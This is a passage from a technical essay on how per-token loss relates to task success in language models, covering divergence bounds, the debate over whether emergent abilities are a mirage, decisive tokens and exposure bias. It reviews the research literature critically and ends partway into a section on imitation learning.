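A low enough loss does limit how often a model can fail. Let $P$ be the source's probability distribution over whole outputs of $T$ tokens, and $Q$ the distribution of the outputs that the model produces by sampling at a temperature of 1. By the chain rule, the ratio $P/Q$ for a whole output is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum. Averaging over outputs from the source gives

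$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_P\big[D(p_t \,\|\, q_t)\big] = T d,$$

where $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the source's and the model's distributions for token $t$, and $d$ is the average reducible loss per token. The contexts in the average come from the source's own text, just as they do when researchers measure loss. The equation does not assume that tokens or errors are independent.

The next step is to connect this divergence with task success. The total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$ is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Success is such an event, provided that the output alone determines whether the task succeeded. If $S_P$ and $S_Q$ are the success rates of the source and the model, the gap between them cannot exceed the total variation distance. Two standard inequalities, which *Minimax Statistical Estimation under Wasserstein Contamination*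 (2023) sets out together, limit that distance in terms of $D$, short for $D(P \,\|\, Q)$:

$$|S_P - S_Q| \le \sqrt{D/2} \quad \text{(Pinsker)}, \qquad |S_P - S_Q| \le \sqrt{1 - \exp(-D)} \quad \text{(Bretagnolle–Huber)}.$$

*On f-Divergences* (2018) notes that Pinsker's inequality gives the tighter limit for divergences up to 1.594 nats, and the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality gives the tighter limit above that.

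A third limit follows from the data-processing inequality, which *Fano's inequality for random variables* (Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz, 2017) applies to single events. Recording only whether each output succeeds cannot increase the divergence between source and model. When the source always succeeds, the divergence between these records is $-\ln S_Q$, where $S_Q$ is the model's probability of success. This is at most $D$, the divergence between the full outputs, so the model succeeds with probability at least $\exp(-D)$.

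For an output of 200 tokens, the three limits are as follows.

| Reducible loss per token | Total divergence | Largest gap (Pinsker) | Largest gap (Bretagnolle–Huber) | Lowest success rate if the source always succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 2 nats | 100 points | 93 points | 13.5% |
| 0.001 nats | 0.2 nats | 32 points | 43 points | 82% |
| 0.0001 nats | 0.02 nats | 10 points | 14 points | 98% |

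At 0.0001 nats per token, if the source succeeds 95 percent of the time, Pinsker's inequality implies that the model succeeds at least 85 percent of the time. At 0.01 nats, Pinsker's inequality only implies that the two success rates differ by at most 100 points, which is true of any two success rates. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality only implies that the model succeeds at least 2 percent of the time.

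Pinsker's inequality stops limiting the gap in success rate between the source and the model once the total reducible loss reaches 2 nats, which takes 200 tokens at 0.01 nats each or 20,000 tokens at 0.0001. The Bretagnolle–Huber limit stays below 100 points, but at 5 nats it already allows a gap of 99.7. In practice, both limits stop being useful sooner, because once a limit exceeds the source's success rate, the model could fail every time without violating it. If the source succeeds 90 percent of the time and the reducible loss is 0.01 nats per token, this happens after about 165 tokens.

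In the example with one decisive token, the source always succeeds, the divergence is 5 nats, and the model succeeds with probability exp(−5), the lowest rate that the third limit allows. A better inequality would therefore not help much, and only information about where the divergence falls could improve the guarantee. Research on imitation learning, in which a program learns by copying an expert, adds assumptions of this kind to show how errors grow with the length of a task.

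For real models, the guarantee is almost always vacuous. The Chinchilla formula gives that model a reducible loss of about a quarter of a nat per token, and at that rate Pinsker's inequality gives no useful bound after 8 tokens. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Coverage Principle* that the divergence also can't be checked directly, because the source's distribution is unknown.

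Researchers can measure the difference between two models' divergences by subtracting their losses on the same text, because the irreducible part cancels out. But the inequalities require each model's full divergence, so a model whose loss is 0.01 nats lower than another's is not guaranteed to succeed more often.

The average also covers the whole corpus, while a user may care about one kind of text. Suppose mathematical proofs make up 1 percent of the tokens and all the reducible loss falls on them. An average reducible loss of 0.01 nats per token would then mean 1 nat per token in proofs.

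The guarantee also doesn't cover greedy decoding, which produces a different distribution of outputs. In the coin example, sampling from the perfect model matches the source exactly, but greedy decoding outputs the same side of the coin every time. That behavior would be fine for a task with one right answer, but not for simulating a coin.

Chen and colleagues examined why models do so much better than these limits suggest. They considered systems that draw $N$ answers and keep the best one. Estimated from the divergence $D$ alone, the number of draws needed to come within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of full success is roughly $\exp(D/\varepsilon)$. With a divergence of 2 nats and a tolerance of 10 percentage points, that is almost 500 million draws, and doubling the length of the answer would square the number.

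Chen and colleagues proposed a different measure, the coverage profile, which is the probability that an answer from the source is at least $N$ times as likely under the source as under the model. The divergence is the mean of the logarithm of this ratio, so many small discrepancies can make it large even if the model rarely gives a good answer far too little probability. When they trained models on a graph-reasoning task, the divergence grew in proportion to the length of the answer, but the coverage profile did not get worse. The coverage profile also predicted success better than the divergence did when the system drew many answers. This helps explain how a model can have a large total divergence and still solve long problems.

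### When the source is wrong

All of these guarantees compare the model with its source, which is mostly text that people wrote. Kalai and colleagues observe that a training corpus "inevitably contains errors and half-truths". If the people who wrote the corpus got a certain kind of calculation right 60 percent of the time, a model that matched them perfectly would have no reducible loss and still be right 60 percent of the time. With a total divergence of 0.02 nats, Pinsker's inequality would allow the model a success rate between 50 and 70 percent.

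Kalai and colleagues also show that training on a corpus without any errors would still produce a model that makes them. Their argument links writing to the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. They use the model's own probabilities to sort a mixture of valid and invalid statements, half of each. The rate at which the model generates errors is then at least about twice the rate at which this sorting goes wrong. (The exact bound subtracts two corrections, which are small when invalid statements far outnumber valid ones and the model is well calibrated.)

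The sorting is bound to go wrong for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which follow no pattern a model could learn. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates. Under their assumptions, if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model just trained on that data should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

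Such a model is consistent with the guarantees above because it has not matched its source. If the source is always right and the model is wrong 20 percent of the time, the third limit implies a divergence of at least −ln 0.8, or 0.22 nats per statement. For a 20-token statement, a reducible loss of only 0.011 nats per token is therefore enough to allow one false birthday in five.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already derived a bound of this kind for calibrated models, those for which statements given a certain probability occur about that often. *Innovation* (2026) restates the result. If the facts are irregular enough, a calibrated model produces false statements at a rate roughly equal to the "missing mass", the total probability of facts absent from its training data.

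Developers can reduce that rate by training the model further after it has learned from the corpus, but *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* notes that this tends to make the model less calibrated. A model that has learned to say "I don't know" when asked for an unfamiliar birthday makes fewer errors. It also predicts the corpus less well, because the people who wrote the text usually gave a date.

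## How a small difference in loss changes exact-answer accuracy

Ordinary text has many good continuations, so the exponential of the loss is a poor measure of its errors. But some tasks have only one correct output. The sum of 4237 and 5487, written in digits, can only be 9724, and an exact copy of a 500-token document must match the original at every token. On such tasks, the model's loss on the right answer exactly determines its success rate.

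Let the right answer have $T$ tokens, including the end token, and let $q_t$ be the probability that the model gives to token $t$ of that answer when all the earlier tokens are right. A model that samples at a temperature of 1 then writes the whole answer correctly with probability

$$S = \prod_{t=1}^{T} q_t = \exp(-T\ell),$$

where $\ell$ is its average loss per token on the answer. This is the chain rule again, so the tokens need not be independent or equally hard. A perfect model would have no loss on such an answer, which means that all of $\ell$ is excess loss.

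| Excess loss per token | Success on a 5-token answer | Success on a 500-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 nats | 95% | 0.7% |
| 0.005 nats | 98% | 8% |
| 0.001 nats | 99.5% | 61% |

The best and worst models' success rates differ by less than five percentage points on the short answer. On the 500-token answer, halving the loss from 0.010 to 0.005 nats per token multiplies the success rate by twelve. The ratio between two models' success rates is $\exp(T\Delta)$, where $T$ is the answer's length in tokens and $\Delta$ is the difference between their losses per token. A model at 0.015 nats therefore also succeeds twelve times as often as one at 0.020 nats on the 500-token answer, but their success rates are about 0.06 and 0.005 percent, so both would probably score zero on a benchmark.

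The loss in this formula is the loss on the answers themselves, not the average over a training corpus. The formula also applies to one question at a time. Suppose a model has no loss on half the questions and a total loss of 10 nats on each of the others. It gets about half the questions right, but applying the formula to its average total loss of 5 nats gives a success rate of only 0.7 percent. The average success rate is always at least the exponential of minus the average total loss, and the two are equal only when all the questions have the same total loss.

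### The claim that abilities emerge suddenly

When a success rate stays near zero as the loss falls and only later starts to rise, its curve resembles those that started a debate about larger models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They collected examples from five model families.

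On arithmetic problems with two- and three-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 models, introduced in 2020, scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters and about $2 \times 10^{22}$ arithmetic operations of training. Google's LaMDA models did the same until they reached 68 billion parameters and about $10^{23}$ operations. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

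A model's failure on a task also didn't reliably predict that larger models would fail. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on a test of word meanings, and its developers thought its architecture or training objective might be the reason. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance without the architectural changes they had proposed.

Wei and colleagues already suspected that the scoring was part of the explanation, because exact matching on long answers could make many small improvements look like a single sudden one. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that LaMDA's loss on the right answers fell even across model sizes where its scores stayed near chance.

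But they called this explanation incomplete. On three tasks that required written answers, the jump remained under metrics that give partial credit. Many classification tasks also showed jumps, although they don't require long answers. And on the written tasks whose loss they plotted, the loss curve itself bent at the model size where the scores began to rise sharply.

### From a smooth loss to a sharp score

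In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the suspicion about scoring into a formula. They start with a loss per token that falls as a power law in the number of parameters $N$:

$$\ell(N) = (N/c)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha < 0,$$

where $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants. There is no irreducible term, which suits a task with one right answer. The probability of getting a single token right is then

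$$p(N) = \exp(-\ell(N)),$$

and a metric that requires all $T$ tokens to be right gives

$$\text{Accuracy}(N) \approx p(N)^T = \exp\left(-T (N/c)^{\alpha}\right).$$

The last step assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues concede is not true. The calculation also assumes that every token of every question has the same loss, which is a larger simplification.

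"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" compares accuracy with token edit distance, the number of tokens you would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's output into the right answer. If the output needs only replacements, the expected distance is about $T(1-p)$, where $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $p$ is the probability that each token is correct. This distance changes in proportion to the error rate per token, $1-p$.

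Suppose the loss is 1 nat per token at 1 billion parameters and halves each time the model becomes four times as large ($\alpha$ = −0.5). The formulas then give the following values for a five-token answer.

| Parameters | Loss per token | Probability of each right token | Expected wrong tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.00 | 0.37 | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| 4 billion | 0.50 | 0.61 | 2.0 | 8% |
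| 16 billion | 0.25 | 0.78 | 1.1 | 29% |
| 64 billion | 0.125 | 0.88 | 0.6 | 54% |
| 256 billion | 0.0625 | 0.94 | 0.3 | 73% |

The number of wrong tokens falls most between the first two models, where accuracy is still low. A researcher who had tested only the models with 1 and 64 billion parameters would report that accuracy jumped from under 1 percent to more than 50 percent. Schaeffer and colleagues list testing too few large models as one cause of such apparent jumps.

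With an answer of 20 tokens instead of five, a model needs 16 times as many parameters to reach any given accuracy in the table. On the usual logarithmic axis for model size, the longer answer shifts the curve to the right without making it steeper. At any answer length, raising accuracy from 10 to 90 percent requires a 22-fold reduction in loss, which in this example takes almost 500 times as many parameters. Exact matching can therefore explain a long flat stretch in accuracy, but a rapid rise from 10 to 90 percent also requires the loss on the task to fall rapidly.

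Three-digit addition in GPT-3 seems to be a case in which accuracy rises sharply while loss falls smoothly. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) quotes accuracies of 1 percent with 6 billion parameters, 8 percent with 13 billion and 80 percent with 175 billion. If all the questions were equally hard and the model sampled its answers, these accuracies would correspond to total losses of 4.6, 2.5 and 0.22 nats per answer. The loss would have fallen with roughly the 0.8th power of model size between the first two models and the 0.9th power between the last two, so a single power law comes close to all three points.

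Three points are weak evidence for any curve, but the exponent is much larger than the 0.34 that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to the model-size term for ordinary text. Exact matching can make a steep decline in loss look like a jump in accuracy, but it does not explain why the loss on addition declined so steeply.

### The arithmetic experiments

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, after seeing two worked examples. For answers of four or five digits, accuracy seemed to jump at the largest model. When the researchers rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the improvement was gradual.

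They also generated more test questions. A test with 100 questions cannot measure an accuracy below 1 percent, and a model that is right once in 1,000 attempts would score zero on it nine times out of ten. With the larger tests, even the smallest model did better than chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) measures small success rates with another method, PassUntil, which samples answers until one or two pass and estimates the success rate from the number of attempts.

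Schaeffer and colleagues analysed published BIG-Bench results for models they could not query. More than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, exact string match and a multiple-choice score that counts only whether the right option has the highest probability. That figure is harder to interpret without the share of all BIG-Bench tasks that use those metrics, because widely used metrics would account for many of the jumps anyway. In a more direct test, they rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice results with the Brier score, which depends on the probabilities themselves, and the jumps disappeared.

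The researchers also created jumps deliberately. Transformers that classified handwritten characters improved gradually with size, but an ability seemed to emerge when success meant classifying several images in a row correctly. This shows that a metric can produce such a curve, though not that it produced every published one. The paper states that language models may still have emergent abilities. Schaeffer was less cautious when he told Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric.

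Berti and colleagues object that edit distance is a strange measure of arithmetic, because an answer of 2724 instead of 9724 is only one edit away but off by 7,000. They also object that the plots from the larger tests use a logarithmic axis for accuracy, on which a rise from below 10 percent to almost 100 percent looks smooth. This is a fair criticism of the claim that the jump "evaporates". But the logarithmic axis is useful for prediction, because it shows improvements among small models that are hard to see on a linear axis.

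Schaeffer and colleagues may also have used too strict a cut-off when they screened BIG-Bench for jumps. Their screening score is the total change in performance divided by the median change between neighbouring models, and Berti and colleagues report a cut-off of 100. If four models got 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent on a task, the screening score would be only 8.5, although most readers would see a jump.

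### Thresholds in pre-training loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues present the main evidence against a purely metric-based explanation in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They plotted performance against pre-training loss (the model's average loss on its training corpus) instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested a saved copy about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models with 300 million to 6 billion parameters. All the models used the same mixture of English and Chinese text, the same tokenizer and a similar architecture.

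Across 12 benchmarks, models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On eight of the benchmarks, performance improved steadily from the start. On the other four, performance rose above chance only after the loss had fallen to about 2.2 nats. These four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

To test whether the metric caused this pattern, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The probability of the correct option showed the same threshold. The Brier score, for which lower is better, began improving before the threshold, but they argue that this early improvement did not reflect knowledge of the answers. On a balanced four-option test, a model that always puts all its probability on option A scores 1.5, and one that spreads its probability evenly scores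 0.75. A model can therefore improve from 1.5 to 0.75 without learning anything about the questions, and only scores below 0.75 are better than guessing.

They apply the same reasoning to LaMDA's smooth Brier curves. They suspect that the published scores were divided by the number of options. If so, only the largest LaMDA model beat guessing on the four tasks, and there is a threshold that the smooth curves don't show.

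This is good evidence that multiplying token probabilities is not the full explanation, because the answer to an MMLU question is a single letter. It is not evidence against the formula for long answers. GSM8K problems would test that formula better, since the model writes out several steps before its answer, but Du and colleagues used continuous metrics only on the multiple-choice exams. They also define the threshold as the loss below which performance starts to rise above chance, and that rise can be gradual.

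The value of 2.2 nats applies only to the corpus and tokenizer used to obtain it. In a 2025 experiment by Elhady and colleagues, cited by Berti and colleagues, two models had the same perplexity but very different abilities after a change in the type of data. Equal loss therefore seems to imply equal ability only when the training data are similar.

### Newer evidence

More recent experiments suggest that some jumps come from chance differences between training runs. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) repeated training with different random seeds, which determine things like a network's starting parameters. According to Berti and colleagues, Zhao and Qin's team trained 200 to 250 small Transformers at each size on counting and addition. The team also partly reset two Qwen models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and retrained each with 80 seeds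 on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions.

Near the model size at which an ability appeared, the runs fell into two groups, one that mostly failed and one that mostly succeeded. The chance of landing in the successful group rose smoothly with size. A curve with one run at each size could therefore show either a sudden or a gradual improvement, depending on the seeds. The two groups also appeared when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of loss, so the metric had not created them. Developers rarely train their largest models more than once, so it is hard to tell how many published jumps depended on the seed.

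Berti and colleagues also report two studies with conflicting findings. Sun and Wang (2025) analysed leaderboard results for 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any of them. But pooling models from many developers could hide a jump that happens at a different model size in each family. Gu and colleagues (2025) found sharp transitions when they trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies. Below a certain share of biographies in the mixture, a model learned almost none of the facts, even after training on each one thousands of times. The transitions also appeared in the loss on new text.

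*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, change abruptly at the same point in training. These measures describe the text that a small model writes as it learns, so they provide little evidence about whether larger models suddenly become able to solve problems. A broader review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. It leaves open which jumps reflect a change in the model's internal mechanisms.

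### When only the whole answer counts

A jump in accuracy can matter even if the choice of metric causes it. Someone who needs the sum of two numbers cannot use 2724 when the answer is 9724, even though three of the four digits are right, so exact matching is the appropriate metric for that person. In the 500-token example, lowering the loss by 0.009 nats per token raises the success rate from 0.7 to 61 percent. That gain is no less valuable because each token became only slightly more likely.

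Partial credit makes more sense when a mostly correct output is useful. A translator can correct one wrong word in a draft far faster than she can translate the whole text, so the number of errors matters more to her than the share of perfect drafts. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the best metric depends on what people want. They knew of no study that measured whether human judgments of quality have thresholds of this kind.

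The cause of a jump in accuracy affects how well a developer can anticipate it. If the jump comes from multiplying token probabilities, a developer can measure the loss on correct answers in small models and anticipate the improvement while accuracy is still near zero. This is much harder if the jump comes from a threshold like the one Du and colleagues found on MMLU, because even the probability of the right answer stays at chance in small models. Schaeffer and colleagues mention the fear that larger models could acquire dangerous capabilities without warning. A dangerous capability that requires a long, exact output could become usable just as quickly in either case, but measurements on smaller models would provide warning only if the jump came from multiplying token probabilities.

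## How many tokens decide the outcome

An exact copy must be right at every token, but in most long outputs many tokens are harmless choices of wording. The exponent in the success formula should therefore count only decisive tokens, those that materially change the chance that the final output is right.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens and gets each one right with probability 0.99. If all of them must be right, it succeeds about 0.004 percent of the time. If only 50 of them must be right, it succeeds about 60 percent of the time ($0.99^{50}$).

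On average, the model makes ten errors in both cases, but in the second case nine and a half of them are harmless. If all ten expected errors fell on the 50 decisive tokens, each of those tokens would have an error rate of 20 percent, and the chance of success would be about 0.001 percent, lower than if every token mattered. A count of decisive tokens is therefore useful only together with the error rate at those tokens.

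### Resampling from each token

The most direct way to find decisive tokens is to change a token and see whether the final answer changes. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) did this in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, using GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, on 30 questions from each of seven tasks. The model first wrote one answer to each question, for example by greedy decoding. At every token of that answer, they took up to ten alternatives with a probability of at least 5 percent and had the model continue 30 times from each. A second model extracted the final answers. They then weighted these answers by their probabilities to get the distribution of final answers at each position.

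In one question from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining several facts, the most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney, until token 34. There the model named Mia Sara as the actress born on a certain date, and the distribution over final answers collapsed to that wrong answer. In a GSM8K word problem, the final answer depended on opening brackets that introduced unnecessary details.

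A statistical test found at least one abrupt shift in 27 percent of the GSM8K answers, 43 percent of the MMLU answers and 63 percent of the answers to a puzzle about the last letters of names, but none in a coin-flip task. In most answers without a shift, one final answer remained highly probable throughout. Whether a token is decisive therefore depends on the model, the question and the text.

Bigelow and colleagues also estimated how often a model would sample a whole answer without drawing a token that greatly changes the distribution of final answers. With two possible answers, their threshold for such a change corresponds to a shift of about 42 percentage points. This survival rate averaged between 13 and 33 percent, depending on the task, which corresponds to roughly one or two such draws per answer. A few tokens caused sudden drops in survival, but in most cases the risk built up gradually.

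These rates may include answers that changed from wrong to right, so they are not error rates. The 5 percent cut-off excludes the kind of mistake in the 50-token example, where the wrong alternatives have a combined probability of only 1 percent. Including such alternatives would take a lot of compute, since the procedure already used about a million tokens per answer.

### Tokens that depend on distant text

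Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, looked for "key tokens" in a different sense. They wanted to know why perplexity says so little about how well models use long documents. For each token $x_i$, they compared a model's prediction from all the preceding text with its prediction from only the last $K$ tokens:

$$\text{LSD}(x_i) = \ln P(x_i \mid \text{all preceding text}) - \ln P(x_i \mid \text{last } K \text{ tokens}).$$

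A long-short difference (LSD) of 2 means the distant text makes the token about 7.4 times more probable. In a collection of government reports, fewer than 10 percent of tokens scored above 2.

Fang and colleagues then computed perplexity on the key tokens alone, with $K$ set to 4,096. Across a set of long-context models, this measure had a correlation of −0.96 with scores on LongBench, a set of long-document tasks, compared with −0.18 for ordinary perplexity. Lower perplexity is better, so a good measure should correlate negatively with scores. When selecting the key tokens, they also excluded tokens that a strong model predicted badly even with the full text. Without that filter, the correlation almost disappeared.

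The share of key tokens also depends on the threshold. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) counted every token whose prediction improved at all when the context doubled. These made up more than 40 percent of tokens in almost all settings.

More importantly, a token can depend on distant text without deciding whether a task succeeds, and it can decide the outcome without depending on distant text. The questions and answers that Bigelow and colleagues studied would fit within 4,096 tokens, so with a window of that size, every token in them would have a long-short difference of zero, including the one at which GPT-3.5 chose the wrong actress. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) found that two versions of the key-token measure worked less well than ordinary perplexity for comparing reasoning strategies, with rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62,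 compared with 0.82 for perplexity. The reasoning was probably too short for distant text to matter.

### The two-rate formula

In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues use the measurements by Fang's team to revise the formula that LeCun made popular. They divide an output of $n$ tokens into $k$ key tokens, with error rate $e_{\text{key}}$, and the rest, with a much lower rate $e_{\text{non}}$:

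$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k \, (1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}.$$

They argue that $e_{\text{non}}$ approaches zero as context accumulates, and that reliability therefore depends mainly on $k$. They also hypothesise that $k$ grows more slowly than $n$, because even a book-length argument might need only a limited number of critical decisions. The chance of success falls as a power of $n$ if $k$ grows with the logarithm of $n$, and stops falling if $k$ stops growing.

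The table below shows how much this hypothesis matters, assuming 50 key tokens in an output of 1,000 tokens, an error rate of 1 percent at each key token and no harmful errors elsewhere.

| Growth of key tokens | Success at 1,000 tokens | At 10,000 | At 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to length | 60% | 0.7% | practically 0 |
| With the square root of length | 60% | 20% | 0.7% |
| With the logarithm of length | 60% | 51% | 43% |
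| No growth | 60% | 60% | 60% |

In the first row, decay is still exponential but 20 times slower than if every token were decisive, so the 50% horizon is about 1,380 tokens instead of 69.

The other rows also require the rate of harmful errors at the remaining tokens to fall fast enough. At a constant rate of 1 in 100,000, these errors alone would reduce the chance of success after 100,000 tokens to 37 percent. Even a rate that approaches zero may fall too slowly. If it were inversely proportional to the square root of the token's position, the expected number of errors would still grow with the square root of the output's length.

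The paper does not measure how $k$ grows. It proposes in its theoretical part that $k$ grows more slowly than $n$, but describes the share $k/n$ as "small and stable" when discussing the evidence. These claims conflict, because a stable share means that $k$ grows in proportion to length, as in the first row of the table.

The evidence that a small share of tokens decides the outcome is also weaker than it looks, because it combines measurements of different things. Fang's team found that about 9 percent of tokens are much easier to predict with distant text. A similar figure of 5 to 10 percent comes from adversarial attacks, in which researchers flip a model's decision by altering selected tokens of its input. The paper treats the agreement between these figures as a sign of a structural property of language, but neither figure is the share of a model's output tokens that decide whether a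 task succeeds. The paper also attributes the correlation of −0.96 to all tokens with a long-short difference above 2, although Fang's team obtained it only with their second filter.

The paper also argues that $k$ must be effectively bounded because one system compresses its context by 99 percent with little loss of accuracy. But a system that keeps one token in every hundred keeps ten times as many when the text is ten times as long, so its success is equally consistent with $k$ growing in proportion to the length of the text. The paper acknowledges that no one has yet measured $k$ and the two error rates together on a single benchmark. The formula is a reasonable way to organise the question, but it does not show that decay is slower than exponential.

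### Evidence from reinforcement learning

Other evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model when an automatic check finds its final answer correct. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied which tokens this training needs. They sorted tokens by the entropy of the model's predictions, which is close to zero when the model is almost certain of the next token. Of more than a million tokens of reasoning by Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model, about half had an entropy below 0.01 nats and only a fifth were above 0.672. Entropy tended to be highest at words such as "however", "thus" and "suppose", and lowest at word endings and parts of mathematical expressions.

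Wang and colleagues then trained models on mathematical problems, updating them only on the 20 percent of tokens with the highest entropy. They tested the models on the 2024 and 2025 exams of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Compared with ordinary training on all tokens, the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, scored 7.7 points higher on the 2024 exam and 11.0 points higher on the 2025 one. The gains were about 5 points on each exam for the 14-billion-parameter model and about 1 point for the 8-billion one. When they trained the 8-billion model only on the other 80 percent of tokens, its performance dropped sharply.

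This is good evidence that a minority of tokens provides most of the useful training signal. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) offers a reason: when a model is nearly certain of a token, knowing whether the answer was right can change that token's expected probability only a little. But a token can provide little training signal and still be essential. Wang and colleagues found that raising the temperature at low-entropy tokens, which the model normally gets right, could make it write nonsense.

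Later work also questions the sharp cut-off. *Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) found that tokens with the same word stem often occur with both high and low entropy, and that low-entropy tokens include important reasoning tokens. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) keeps the low-entropy tokens in training but applies different constraints to them.

In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team tested more directly how individual tokens affect the outcome. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning, called SimpleRL and DAPO after their training methods. The original model wrote the solution, but wherever its predictions differed enough from those of a trained version, the trained version chose the token. They also ran the experiment in reverse, inserting the original model's choices into the trained version's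 solutions. The table gives the results on AIME 2024, counting only swaps that changed the token.

| Model writing the solution | Model choosing the swapped tokens | Tokens changed per solution | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| Original | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| SimpleRL | Original | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
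| DAPO | Original | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

A few percent of tokens account for nearly all the difference between the original and trained models. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps increased, so no single token was responsible. Many of the swapped tokens looked equally reasonable to a human reader. With DAPO, the models also disagreed at many positions where the original had been confident, which suggests an entropy cut-off would miss some of the tokens that matter.

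The experiment identifies tokens that explain why one model outperforms another, but it does not count all the tokens on which success depends. If both models reliably write the correct digit in an equation, that digit never appears among the swaps, even though a wrong digit would make the answer wrong.

The methods also select different kinds of tokens. Wang and colleagues found that parts of mathematical expressions were typical low-entropy tokens. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) selects branching points using a model's confidence, and these were mostly variables, digits and operators. On AIME 2024, 83 percent of its branching points fell within or just after a key reasoning step. A percentage from one method therefore cannot simply be used as $k/n$ in another.

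### How the number of decisive tokens grows

Testing the growth hypothesis would require measuring decisive tokens in tasks of the same kind but different lengths, and none of these studies did that. The 20 percent in the experiments by Wang and colleagues is especially uninformative because they chose it themselves, and with any fixed share, the number of tokens counted as decisive grows in proportion to the total.

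The swapping experiment allows a rough comparison of shorter and longer solutions. Its counts and percentages imply that solutions were about 1,000 tokens long with SimpleRL's choices and about 3,600 with DAPO's. The share of changed tokens was higher in the longer solutions. It would have been lower if the number of changed tokens grew more slowly than solution length, as the hypothesis predicts. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because DAPO was also the stronger model and differed more from the original.

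The Qwen team found that the original and trained models differed most near the start of a solution, less in the middle and slightly more again at the end. Because the team measured position as a fraction of the solution's length, this doesn't show that a model makes most of its important choices early and adds few in a longer solution. The same pattern would appear if a solution ten times as long had ten times as many of these differences. Individual solutions also had large differences scattered throughout.

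The number of tokens that decide whether an output is correct probably depends on the task. A long report may elaborate on a conclusion that the model settled in the first paragraph, and most of the later tokens could then vary without making the report wrong. When a model adds up 1,000 receipts, however, it must read every amount correctly, so each new receipt adds at least one decisive token. For tasks like this, the number of decisive tokens grows in proportion to length, and the model can handle longer tasks only by making fewer errors at each decision or by correcting the errors it makes.

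## Theory of errors when a model continues its own text

The error rate at a decisive token may depend on the text that the model is continuing. Teacher forcing trains a model to predict each token from human-written text, but when the model generates an answer, its context also includes its own earlier tokens. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. As in Razied's chess example, one mistake might lead to a context unlike anything in the training data, where further mistakes are more likely.

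If this happens, an error rate measured on human text underestimates the error rate in long outputs. The theory of imitation learning shows how large the underestimate can be.

### Text generation as imitation

A standard example in imitation learning is a self-driving car that learns from recordings of a human driver. At each step the car is in some state, such as a position and direction on the road. It takes an action, such as turning the wheel, which leads to the next state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The number of steps in the task is its horizon, written $T$. (This is not the same as the 50% horizon in earlier sections.)

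Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, translated text generation into these terms.

| Term | Driving | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| State | Position and direction of the car | All the text so far |
| Action | A movement of the wheel | The next token |
| Expert | The human driver | The source of the training text |
| Policy | The driving program | The language model |
| Horizon $T$ | Number of steering decisions | Number of tokens |

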